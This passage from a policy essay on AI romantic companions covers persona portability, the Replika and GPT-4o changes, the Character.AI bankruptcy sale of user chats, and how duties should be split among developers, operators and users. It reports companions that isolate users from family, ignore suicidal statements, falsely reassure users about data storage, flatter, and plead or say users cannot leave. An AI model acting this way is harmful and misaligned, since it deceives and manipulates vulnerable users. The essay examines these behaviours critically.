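| Description | Yes, if she wrote it or can see it | Another model interprets the same words differently |
| Chats | Often, through an export | They are usually too long to give to a new model in full |
| Memory notes | Sometimes, by exporting or copying them | The new service chooses which notes to use in its own way |
| Hidden instructions and filters | No | The new operator has its own |
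| Trained model | Only if the developer has published its weights | She needs a powerful enough computer or a company to run it |

Exports are less common on other services. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, examined the 14 platforms their interviewees used. Five let users archive chats inside the app, and four let them export a full history.

Even a complete export can be too long for a new model to read at once. At 50 replies a day, Daniel's side of two years of conversation comes to about 2.2 million words, or roughly 2.9 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). A model that accepts a million tokens at a time could take in about a third of that, and her own messages would add to the total. Someone has to cut or summarize the rest, so the new Daniel will be based on an incomplete record.

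If she runs Daniel on her own computer, no company can take any of this away, but she could lose it if her disk fails. A stranger who chats with a published Daniel is in the weakest position, because he depends on both the platform and Daniel's author. One of Ma and colleagues' interviewees fell in love with a character written by another user, which that user then sold. The interviewee wrote a farewell story to give the relationship an ending.

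### A change of rules: Replika in 2023

When Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika in February 2023, users kept their companions' names, appearance and history, but many felt that the companion they knew had gone. Some called theirs "lobotomized", and moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention services. The Italian order issued days earlier didn't require a change for adults in other countries.

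In late March, Luka let people who had signed up before February 1 return to the January version. It could do so because it still had the old version.

Julian De Freitas and three colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*. They found that the update led users to see their companion's identity as broken, and that those who saw it this way were more likely to mourn and to value the "new" companion less. Follow-up experiments supported this explanation. The people who posted about the update were probably among the most upset, so the study is better evidence of why users grieved than of how many did.

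For users, a persona's identity evidently depends on how it responds as well as what it remembers. An export wouldn't have solved the problem for Replika's users, because they already had the memories.

### A change of model: GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It suddenly replaced the model in August 2025, then restored it within days for paying customers after users protested. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, the day before Valentine's Day.

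OpenAI's main reason for retiring GPT-4o was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It also said it had used feedback from people who liked GPT-4o to improve the personality of newer models and give users more control over the models' tone. Supporting an old model takes computing power and staff time that a company could use for models with far more users.

The 0.1% figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could use it, because only paying users could select it and most ChatGPT users didn't pay. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so even a small share could mean several hundred thousand people.

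Protesters signed petitions and posted under the hashtag #keep4o. Huiqian Lai analyzed 1,482 social media posts from the first wave of protests, in August 2025. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, while others were attached to it as a companion. Lai found that losing the choice of model was an important reason individual complaints became a collective protest. Posts under a protest hashtag come from people who object, so they can't show how many users preferred the newer model or didn't notice the change.

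Safety was also a reason to retire GPT-4o, though OpenAI didn't give it as its reason. In April 2025 the company reversed an update that made the model too flattering, and families have since sued over deaths that followed long conversations with the model. The agreeable manner that users missed may have been part of the risk. Even when a company has good reasons to make a model less flattering, doing so changes every persona that runs on it.

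Daniel's author could paste his description into a newer model, and he might have the same trade and still say "love", but his temperament would be different. She couldn't run GPT-4o herself, because OpenAI hasn't published its weights. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes it possible to bring a model back, but doesn't give users a right to talk to it.

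### Closure

When a service closes, the persona loses its model, its memory and the place where users could reach it, all at once. The companion app Soulmate shut down at the end of September 2023. The communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users, whose reactions ranged from indifference to grief like that after a death. Some users tried to recreate their companion on another service.

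Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, which let it look for a buyer under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable bid to keep it running. It also reminded them that they could export their data or delete their accounts.

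### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI divided its assets into two main parts. Disney opened the bidding for a license to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC opened the bidding for the platform itself, offering $10 million in cash and agreeing to take on some liabilities (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

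In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to the terms of the platform sale, as described in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, along with IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given flagged users. Under the proposed terms, the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and it could pass the data on.

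The attorneys general also complained that nobody knew who was behind Smirks and Pangs, which had been set up one day before Character.AI chose it. The company then identified its backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, and the judge approved it as lead bidder, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). Knowing the backer makes the buyer easier to hold to account but doesn't limit what it can do with the chats.

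US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if the company's privacy policy promised not to transfer it. Character.AI's policy told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argues the policy still permits it to transfer user chats in its bankruptcy sale. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). Companies often promise not to sell data while reserving the right to transfer it with the whole business, an exception that a user who read only the promise would hardly expect.

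The Trustee quoted a reply in which the chatbot told a user that it would share nothing "unless you give the okay". A user who trusts the character may take its word over a policy she hasn't read.

The Trustee's office appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, on November 18 to advise the court. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Thomson and the Trustee dropped their objections to the lead bidder once they knew who was backing it. Dropping those objections was not an endorsement of the final sale.

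On December 2, Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs the winning bidder for its platform, at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a perpetual, non-exclusive license to some of the intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million.

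The company denied selling data to a data buyer. It said that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that under-18 accounts and their data would not transfer. As of December 5, the bankruptcy judge hasn't approved either sale, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8. If he approves them, the company expects to complete both around December 31.

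### Keeping the companion means moving the chats

The company has a point about the chat histories, because if the app were sold without them, every long-running companion on the platform would lose its record of past conversations. The attorneys general want the sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data, but almost all the data in a romance is sensitive. Excluding it could harm an adult who wants to keep talking to her AI partner as much as closing the service would.

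Whatever the buyer's reasons for wanting the data today, it could use the data differently next year. The company's announcement described Smirks and Pangs as committed to high privacy standards, but that protects users much less than a condition in the court's order would. The judge could require the buyer to follow the existing policy, delete data on request and ask users before passing their data on. Users would keep their companions under all three conditions.

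He could also let each adult decide whether her account should transfer, but the outcome would depend largely on what happens to the accounts of people who don't answer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces the figure for US accounts to Kentucky's complaint, which counted accounts created. The Trustee put active users at 12 million a month worldwide. If each active user has one account, at least nine million of the US accounts are dormant. Transferring them by default would give a new owner the secrets of people who have forgotten the app, but if the default were deletion, some people would lose a companion because they missed an email. Deletion after several reminders seems the better default for accounts that nobody has opened in a year, since their owners have less to lose from it.

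Excluding under-18 accounts from the transfer only partly answers a central objection. The exclusion relies on the ages the company has on record, so the account of a 15-year-old who passed as an adult would be transferred too. The company also hasn't explained what will happen to a character that a 17-year-old published and an adult now treats as a partner. The character may count as the minor's data, but the adult's chats with it are also the adult's data.

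Jones points out that deleting children's chats doesn't remove what a model learned from them, and that models can sometimes reproduce personal information from their training. He wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models. Destroying the models would be a stronger remedy, and it has precedents. In 2022 the operator of Kurbo, a weight-loss program for children, had to destroy models built with data from under-13s, and the FTC imposed a similar order on the photo app Everalbum.

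Neither of those products was a romantic companion. Destroying Character.AI's models would protect the children whose chats were used to train them, but it would also change every adult user's companion as abruptly as the loss of GPT-4o did. A court could reduce this conflict by giving the company time to train a replacement on data it had a right to use, if someone were willing to pay for the training.

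### What people tell a companion

A change of owner matters so much because users may have told their companions intimate details. In 2025, Ma and colleagues interviewed 17 adults, mostly recruited through social media and companion forums, about how their relationships with AI began, deepened and ended. All 17 became more open as they grew closer to the companion, and 13 disclosed personal details such as sexual experiences, traumatic memories, medical conditions or their finances.

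Eleven users worried that other people, especially friends, family and colleagues, might see their conversations. Seven worried about what the platform did with their data. So a sale between companies may not be what users fear most, although a new owner with weak security could expose their conversations.

Companions sometimes influenced what people revealed. One woman hesitated to send a photo of herself, but sent it after her companion on ChatGPT assured her that it wouldn't store the photo. Another interviewee's companion discouraged him from sending pictures of his face. Neither user got an accurate account of the company's practices from their companion.

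Some interviewees used false names, separate accounts or a model on their own computer. They also tried to protect other people's identities, which matters because chats with a companion are rarely about only one person. Daniel's author, for example, has told him about her sister's quarrels and her own marriage, but neither her sister nor her spouse agreed to OpenAI's terms.

Interviewees often cared more about keeping a record than about privacy. Eleven stressed preserving memories of the relationship, and many saved screenshots or full histories after a breakup. One moved his AI partner to a new platform but left the old data where it was, because "that body is still part of her in a way". The study can't show how common any of this is because it interviewed only 17 volunteers. Only seven of them had been through a breakup, and the others described an imagined one.

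### What data protection law gives users

Under the EU's GDPR, Daniel's author can get a copy of her personal data from the company that runs him, which should include memory notes such as "argues with her sister". She can also take the data she provided, in a machine-readable format, to another service if the company processes it by automated means under a contract or with her consent.

The second right covers only data the person "provided", which EU regulators interpret to include what she typed and how she used the service, but not what the company inferred from it. Her messages qualify, but a profile that the software wrote about her probably doesn't. It is unclear whether Daniel's replies qualify, because the model produced them. She might get the replies through the right to a copy, at least where they concern her, but neither right gives her the model.

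A user can ask the company to erase her data, but the right has exceptions and is hard to apply to a trained model. Some services also don't offer partial erasure. A Nomi user interviewed by Ma and colleagues could clear a chat history only by deleting the character.

EU consumer law gives customers some protection. Under the Digital Content Directive, a customer can end her contract without charge if a change makes the service noticeably worse for her, generally within 30 days. She can then retrieve content she created that isn't personal data, which would include Daniel's description. She can't end the contract this way if the company lets her keep the unchanged version at no extra cost, so companies have a reason to keep the old version available, as Luka did in March 2023.

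California's privacy law lets people obtain and delete their data, but it doesn't treat a transfer in a bankruptcy as a "sale" if the buyer takes over the business and uses the data consistently with the law. The buyer must give notice before using the data in a way that materially conflicts with the original promises. Opting out of sales may therefore not stop a Californian's chats from being transferred with the app.

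### Notice, export and gradual withdrawal

Advance notice costs companies little and gives people time to save their chats or say goodbye. Many of Kirk and colleagues' participants chose to do so when they had the chance. China's draft rules would require companies to take steps such as giving advance notice when they withdraw a companion feature.

Advance notice has limits. OpenAI gave 15 days' warning of GPT-4o's final retirement, and users still protested. A countdown may also make some of the distress start earlier, as the last week of Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests. The strongest objection is that a company that discovers its companions encouraging self-harm shouldn't wait a month to stop them. A sensible rule would exempt safety repairs from the notice period but require companies to explain them afterwards, to discourage them from labelling other unpopular changes as safety repairs.

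The case for export is stronger, because people may have put years of writing into a persona and can't recreate it from memory. An export that included the description, the memory notes and both sides of the chats would also make it easier to leave a company that treats its users badly. But one file would then hold everything a jealous husband or a thief might look for, and some people would take it to a service with no crisis protocol. Companies can reduce the first risk by checking identity and delaying the download by a day, but they can't do much about the second without trapping users.

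Gradual withdrawal is harder to justify as a general duty. Character.AI cut minors' chat time before it ended their access, but it treated all of them alike, so there is no way to tell from this case whether tapering helped. For adults, a company could run the old model alongside the new one for a few months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o for paying customers. This lets people adjust and compare, but it is expensive, and it keeps them attached to a model that may be more harmful than its replacement. Publishing the old model's weights would preserve the companion indefinitely, but the company would lose any power to correct it.

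A company that has run out of money can't keep an old model online, and it may have no engineers left to build an export tool. Lawmakers who want users to have such a tool would need to require it while the company is still solvent.

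## How should responsibility be divided between developer, operator, character author and user?

Most of the responsibility for a user-built companion should rest with the operator. A user should be responsible for what she requested, but not for what the service added. The developer should be responsible for the temperament it trained into the model, and a character author for harmful instructions she publishes. No single principle leads to this division. Each of the five competing principles in the debate gives a bad result in at least one of the four cases below.

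Suppose the same thing happens in each case. Daniel's description includes an instruction to be jealous. Over three months he persuades the person chatting with him to stop seeing family, although the description doesn't mention doing this. When that person then says that life isn't worth living, Daniel replies in character without suggesting any help.

| Principle | Private, on ChatGPT | Published, used by a stranger | App that rents its model | Home computer |
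|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator answers for everything its service can do | OpenAI answers for all of it, even the jealousy she requested | The platform answers; the author doesn't | The app answers; the developer has little reason to fix the model | Nobody answers except the user herself |
| Duties follow control | OpenAI answers for the model, memory and filters; she answers for the jealousy | Mostly the platform; the author answers for the jealousy | App and developer share the blame and can point at each other | The user answers for nearly everything, even if the user is a child |
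| Duties follow knowledge | OpenAI must act once it notices the crisis | The platform must act; the author knows nothing and owes nothing | Each company may know only part of the story | Nobody knows, so nobody has to act |
| Duties rise with the persona's role | OpenAI owes more, if it can tell that Daniel is a partner | The platform owes more, and perhaps the author who chose the role | The app owes more; the developer may not know the role | Daniel's role is the same, but no company is there to owe anything |
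| Adults answer for what they ask for | She answers for the jealousy, but she never asked to lose her family | The stranger answers only for what he could see | The user answers for her choices, but not for the model's habits | She answers, which seems fair for an adult |

### Making the operator answer for everything

Companies normally have to make their products reasonably safe for foreseeable uses. Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* compares chatbot disclaimers to a carmaker announcing that its brakes sometimes fail and that drivers shouldn't rely on them. Gordon-Tapiero argues in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions* that a companion designed to maximize engagement and encourage dependence could count as defectively designed. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) compare the harm to pollution in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*,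 because companies profit from long and dependent use while users, families and public services bear the consequences.

There is also a practical argument. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests asking who could have prevented a harm and who has the resources to remedy it, instead of who deserves the most blame. OpenAI was better able to prevent harm than Daniel's author and has more resources to remedy it.

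Without a clear rule, some of the blame for a chatbot's behavior may fall on the people it hurt. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided fault for an incident twice, first with the AI system included and then among only the people and companies. One participant first assigned 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user, 15% to the AI and 10% to the victim. With the AI excluded, the same participant assigned about 47% to the company, 41% to the user and 12% to the victim. The company's share would have been 55% if it had absorbed all of the AI's.

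The company would pay $80,000 less on a $1 million loss than if it had absorbed the AI's share. This figure comes from one participant's answer about a leaked manuscript, so it doesn't show how juries usually behave. But when a companion harms its own user, the user is also the victim, so she would bear the whole $80,000.

Taken literally, though, the operator principle makes operators responsible for too much. An operator responsible for every possible conversation would have good reason to block jealous characters in novels as well as jealous AI boyfriends. It would also have to pay when someone spent weeks getting around sound safeguards.

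*Operational Agency* (2026) divides responsibility better. Under its approach, a user who intentionally circumvents robust safeguards can relieve the developer of liability, but the developer can't claim ignorance of risks that appear in its own logs or assessments. A user who types "be jealous" into a box that OpenAI provides isn't circumventing any safeguard. Writing "glow" for "love" does circumvent a filter, but a filter that fails when a user changes one word is hardly robust.

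The principle also works badly for an app that rents its model. The user gets one clear party to claim from, which is an advantage, but the app company can't retrain a model that pleads by default. The developer is best placed to fix that fault and has little reason to do so unless the app company can recover the cost of claims from it.

### Control over each layer

In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) makes the strongest argument for tying duties to control. He points out that a provider can decide how a companion responds, change it at will and end it. Users choose a name and a temperament, but only within a system that the provider defines and can withdraw.

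Lange compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. Even if Roxane knew about the arrangement, she couldn't hold Christian answerable for words that weren't his, and talking to Christian wouldn't reach Cyrano. Similarly, if an update makes Daniel cold, his author can complain to Daniel, but Daniel didn't make the update. Lange concludes that there is a weighty moral reason against inviting people to expect a personal relationship while keeping this power over it, though other reasons can outweigh this one.

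Lange applies a weaker version of the argument to general assistants. A company that can foresee people using its assistant as a companion, and lets them continue without changing anything, must either steer them away or accept the obligations that follow. OpenAI can clearly foresee this use. Lange notes that its head of model behavior has observed that users increasingly confide in ChatGPT and expects such bonds to deepen.

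Control is a good guide to who can prevent a harm, but assigning responsibility by control gives companies an incentive to give up control. A developer that trained a clingy model could publish the weights and say that it no longer controls anything. The developer should therefore still answer for choices it made before release, including how warm the model is by default and whether the model pleads when users leave, but not for what a user later trains into her own copy.

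Splitting duties by layer also makes it hard for an injured user to work out which company is at fault. If an app rents its model, she can't tell whether a cruel reply came from the app's hidden instructions or the developer's training. The fairest arrangement is for the app to compensate her first and then recover the developer's share, since the two companies have a contract and she can't inspect either layer.

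### Knowing that someone is in danger

Therapists already have duties that depend on what a client tells them. These began with the *Tarasoff* case, in which a family sued a university for failing to warn them (Fortune, 2026). In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a mental health professional with good reason to think a client seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Lawfare considers whether AI companies should have a similar duty when they determine that a user is a danger to others or to themselves, and argues that the nature of the relationship and the reliability of the information should limit any such duty.

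A duty to respond to a crisis is best based on what a party knows about the user, because a user's state can change. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* highlights "emergent vulnerabilities", which develop during conversations and which nobody could fully specify beforehand. Daniel's author might be content in March and desperate in June, and an age check in March would not predict that.

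But a chatbot company's information is much less reliable than a therapist's. Fraser and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of its interactions involve suicidal thoughts or intent, which they put at more than a million conversations a week.

Suppose software screens 800 million conversations, of which 1.2 million involve suicidal thoughts. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it will flag about 1.1 million conversations correctly and 4 million wrongly. Showing a helpline number in all five million would do little harm, but sending the police in every case would do serious harm. An operator that suspects a crisis should therefore be required to offer the user help, but should contact anyone else only on much stronger evidence.

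A company's duties should cover what it ought to have noticed as well as what it actually knew. Otherwise, companies could avoid those duties by not looking. All three Western services that Zhan and colleagues studied reserve the right to let authorized staff access users' content, and xAI's stated purposes for doing so with Grok include improving product features. A company that reads chats to improve its product can't plausibly say it had no way to notice those in which users express suicidal thoughts.

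When an operator rents its model from a developer, the developer may process a user's message about suicide while the operator holds three months of chat history that helps explain it. The operator should have to respond to the user, and the developer should have to send the operator any warning that its own software produces.

### What a romantic role adds

People owe more to a spouse or a patient than to a customer. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) examines how these differences should carry over to AI. It describes romantic partnerships as typically combining care with mating, and parent-child relationships as combining care with hierarchy. The paper recommends safeguards against unhealthy dependence because romantic attachment makes people so vulnerable.

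*AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law* (Huntington, 2025) makes the legal version of this argument. Family law often intervenes where unequal power makes a relationship harmful, and Huntington thinks lawmakers should treat the imbalance between technology companies and users the same way, though she doesn't propose treating chatbots as spouses. "When you build for trust, you inherit duties of care," she says in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*.

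It is hard to decide which role a persona has. If the company's label determines the role, a company can call its boyfriend personas "story characters". Labels can also direct attention to the wrong product. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) criticizes a British plan to ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s because teenagers overwhelmingly use ChatGPT, and they treat it as a confidant, not a lover.

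*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) counts any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended. Under this definition, OpenAI would have to examine conversations to find out which users have a companion. A companion's role may also be a poor guide to its danger. Agarwal and colleagues found more signs of disruption to daily life with AI coaches and guardians than with AI romantic partners, though they found this only in forum posts.

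An operator should have greater duties when someone has openly presented the AI as a romantic partner, for example when a company sells an app as one or an author publishes a character as one. For a general assistant, it is simpler to give every user the same basic protections than to try to identify users who are in love with it.

### Is it paternalistic to limit what adults can have?

Daniel's author is 45, knows that he is software and asked for a jealous boyfriend. There is a strong case for leaving her alone. Fraser and colleagues, who want much more regulation, accept that users typically know a chatbot isn't a person and that the evidence doesn't support the stereotype of users as socially deficient. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* suggests that AI partners may help people who have social anxiety, past trauma or few people nearby find a connection they otherwise couldn't.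 Ambrose objects to basing policy on an "addiction" narrative and warns that badly designed rules for children inconvenience adults too.

Many users also consider themselves in charge, and *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes people who saw themselves as directors of their relationships with AI partners. Yet one participant recalled her companion telling her that the autonomy had always been its own, because "you cannot truly leave me." When Ma and colleagues recruited interviewees, several people consulted their AI partners about taking part and then declined. Neither example proves a loss of autonomy, since many people consult a spouse before agreeing to an interview. Unlike a spouse's manner, however, an AI partner's manner comes from a company that earns money when the conversation continues.

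The usual reply to the promise to treat adults like adults is that companies profit from keeping them on the platform. The Next Web (2026) completes the phrase with "who can be retained, monetised, and returned to the platform tomorrow." This is a fair account of the companies' motives, but most sellers profit from things their customers enjoy. The profit motive justifies examining how a company keeps people talking, but not forbidding what they like. Users can't be said to have chosen tactics they never noticed, and De Freitas says of chatbots' emotional tactics in the Columbia interview, "Some of these cues are so social they don't register as design features."

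*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* counts a companion as harmful if someone ends up worse off than with no companion, or worse off than with a more responsibly designed one. Suppose Daniel's author would rate her life at 4 out of 10 without him, 6 with him, and 7 with a version that didn't plead. She is two points better off than with no companion, but one point worse off than she would be without the pleading. If the company added the pleading, it could remove it without taking away anything she asked for.

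If she wrote the plea herself, removing it would override her choice, even if it raised her score. For adults, limits on manipulation should therefore apply to what the company or model adds, not to jealousy that the user requested. The operator should also have to obey when she tells Daniel to stop. This isn't paternalism, because it enforces a decision she has just made, even if that decision contradicts something she wrote on Sunday. The exception is encouragement of suicide, which an operator has good reason to block no matter who asked for it.

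A stranger who chats with a published Daniel has accepted the jealousy only if the platform disclosed it.

Users don't reject all safeguards. Participants in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) were more critical of companies when users couldn't manage a risk alone, when a company dismissed harm that had already happened, or when its intervention hurt them. They also suspected that companies designed guardrails for appearances or to limit liability. An operator that interrupts every sad conversation with the same notice will probably confirm that suspicion.

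### Would companies have to spy on users?

A company can't respond to dependence it hasn't detected, and detecting it usually means studying intimate conversations over weeks or months. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) recommend monitoring users for distress in real time and analyzing combined user data for compulsive use and growing emotional dependence. They consider companies responsible partly because companies are able to monitor users. If lawmakers turned this into a duty to find each dependent user, companies would have to keep a record of how attached every customer was to their chatbot.

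Crisis response doesn't require such a file, because software can screen recent messages without anyone reading them. Dependence is harder to recognize, since three hours a night with a companion could be a serious problem for one person and a hobby for another. Fraser and colleagues note that people don't usually call comparable processes in human relationships dependency.

Regulators would do better to focus on what causes dependence. A developer can use invented conversations to test whether its model pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye, without reading real chats. Operators can show users how long they spend with a companion, much as phones report screen time. Voinea and colleagues also suggest showing users this information.

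This approach will miss some people who are unhappy. A woman who is miserable and spends every evening with Daniel might see only a chart of her hours unless she told him how she felt. That is a serious drawback, but a company that can identify its most dependent customers could also use the information to sell them upgrades.

### Would strict rules drive people to models at home?

People who dislike an operator's rules can avoid those rules by downloading a model. A therapist interviewed for TechRadar's *Being heard and accepted even by a machine can be meaningful* warns that banning apps that relieve loneliness "may just push the issue elsewhere." One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees moved a companion to a home computer after the model behind it changed, but one case is little evidence of how many others would do the same.

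How many users would switch to running a model at home probably depends on the rule. A good home setup takes money and effort, and few people would bother just to avoid seeing a helpline number. A ban on romance or a requirement to show a passport could persuade many more.

Moving to a companion that the user hosts and controls has some benefit for an adult, because no company can rewrite it. Lange exempts such companions from his criticism for this reason. Daniel's author would gain that security but lose the crisis response. The makers of chat programs could partly replace it with a helpline message that works offline and is on by default, but that an adult can switch off.

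Children who download models are a bigger worry. Australia's online safety code covers sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. Fraser and colleagues explain that these sites must enforce terms requiring customers to follow Australian law and the code, provide a way to complain, and report to the regulator. These requirements could deter someone from publishing a model tuned for abusive roleplay, but they can't affect copies that people already have.

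### Can companies hide behind the user's description?

A company could respond to stricter duties by letting users write longer character descriptions and then claiming that everything the chatbot says is the user's creation. Voinea and colleagues accept that users are co-creators. Their example is Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who built a boyfriend called Leo in ChatGPT. She made him "dominant, possessive, and protective yet sweet and naughty" and told him about her sexual fantasies. The chatbot then gave Leo two other lovers, which built on one of those fantasies but was its own addition.

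Voinea and colleagues compare chatbot companies with novelists and game developers. A novelist controls every word but can't change a book that readers already own. When people linked *The Sorrows of Young Werther* to suicides, for example, Goethe couldn't change the copies already sold. A game developer sets the rules and can alter them later. A chatbot company determines less of the content than either, but Voinea and colleagues argue that this doesn't reduce its responsibility, because it can foresee general kinds of harm, watch for them and change the product at any time.

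Terms of service don't remove this responsibility either. Lange imagines a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust and then points to a clause saying that no special relationship was intended. The clause might affect what the client can recover in court, but the adviser is still responsible for having encouraged her expectations.

Users and character authors should still bear some responsibility for what they write. A user who asks for a jealous companion cannot fairly complain that it is jealous. If the company claims that her instructions also caused something worse, it should have to show this, because it controls what is needed to test the claim. The same rule should apply if Daniel is published for others to use. His author should be responsible for a line telling people to avoid their families, but the platform should be responsible if the model produced that advice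 from a line about jealousy.

### Who should owe what

| Duty | Developer | Operator | Character author | User | Where the principles agree or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell operators and downloaders about the model's known habits | Say that it is an AI, what it stores and when the model will change | Label traits such as jealousy when publishing | Tell anyone she shares him with that he is an AI | Broad agreement, since nobody can consent to what they don't know |
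| Age check | None for a bare model; provide an age setting in a complete chat program | Check before offering sexual or romantic features | Mark adult characters | Don't give a child access | Agreement on children; conflict over making adults prove their age |
| Crisis response | Train the model to respond safely; pass on warnings | Detect likely crises and offer help outside the character | Don't write instructions that discourage people from seeking help | None | Agreement on offering help; knowledge may favor calling others, while consent weighs against it |
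| Limits on manipulation | Test for pleading and guilt before release | Add none, and obey a request to stop | Publish no hidden manipulative instructions | Answer for traits she requested, with the right to change her mind | Sharpest conflict: making operators answer for everything would cover requested traits, and consent would exclude them |
| Continuity | Give notice before withdrawing a rented model | Give notice, an export and an explanation of urgent changes | Warn users before removing or selling a character | Keep her own copy | Control and role support it; knowledge of a crisis adds little; consent depends on what the company promised |

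The character author's duties in the table are light because a hobbyist on someone else's platform can do little more than label a character truthfully.

Continuity is the duty most likely to cost a company money without preventing any injury. Under Lange's test, a company should be willing to stand behind whatever its design leads people to expect. If Daniel says "I'll always be here," the operator should either plan for that or stop the model from promising it. Stopping the promise is plainly cheaper, and would be an improvement. Lange also proposes independent review of updates that affect established relationships, and a period in which users can opt out of a new personality. Review would be hard to justify for every small update, but reasonable before a company replaces a model that many companions run on.

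### A list of duties or a general duty of care?

Fraser and colleagues think a list like this will always be too narrow. They want operators to have an open-ended duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests, with specific rules underneath it. Following the rules wouldn't by itself prove that a company had met the duty.

Fraser and colleagues expect companies to object that they can't tell what they are liable for. They say similar pressure led Britain to turn a planned general duty for online platforms into a set of fairly specific rules. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) makes a related objection to US bills, arguing that services unsure what duties of "care" and "loyalty" require may restrict companions for everyone as a precaution. Fraser and colleagues reply that courts already limit broad duties by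 asking what is reasonable, and that regulators and companies could develop guidance together.

Their reply works for foreseeable harm. Courts have long experience of deciding whether a company took reasonable care, and a general duty would cover a new manipulative feature that no legislator had thought to list. The reply works less well for a duty to act in the user's best interests, because an operator might decide that Daniel's author would be better off without him, when that decision should be hers.
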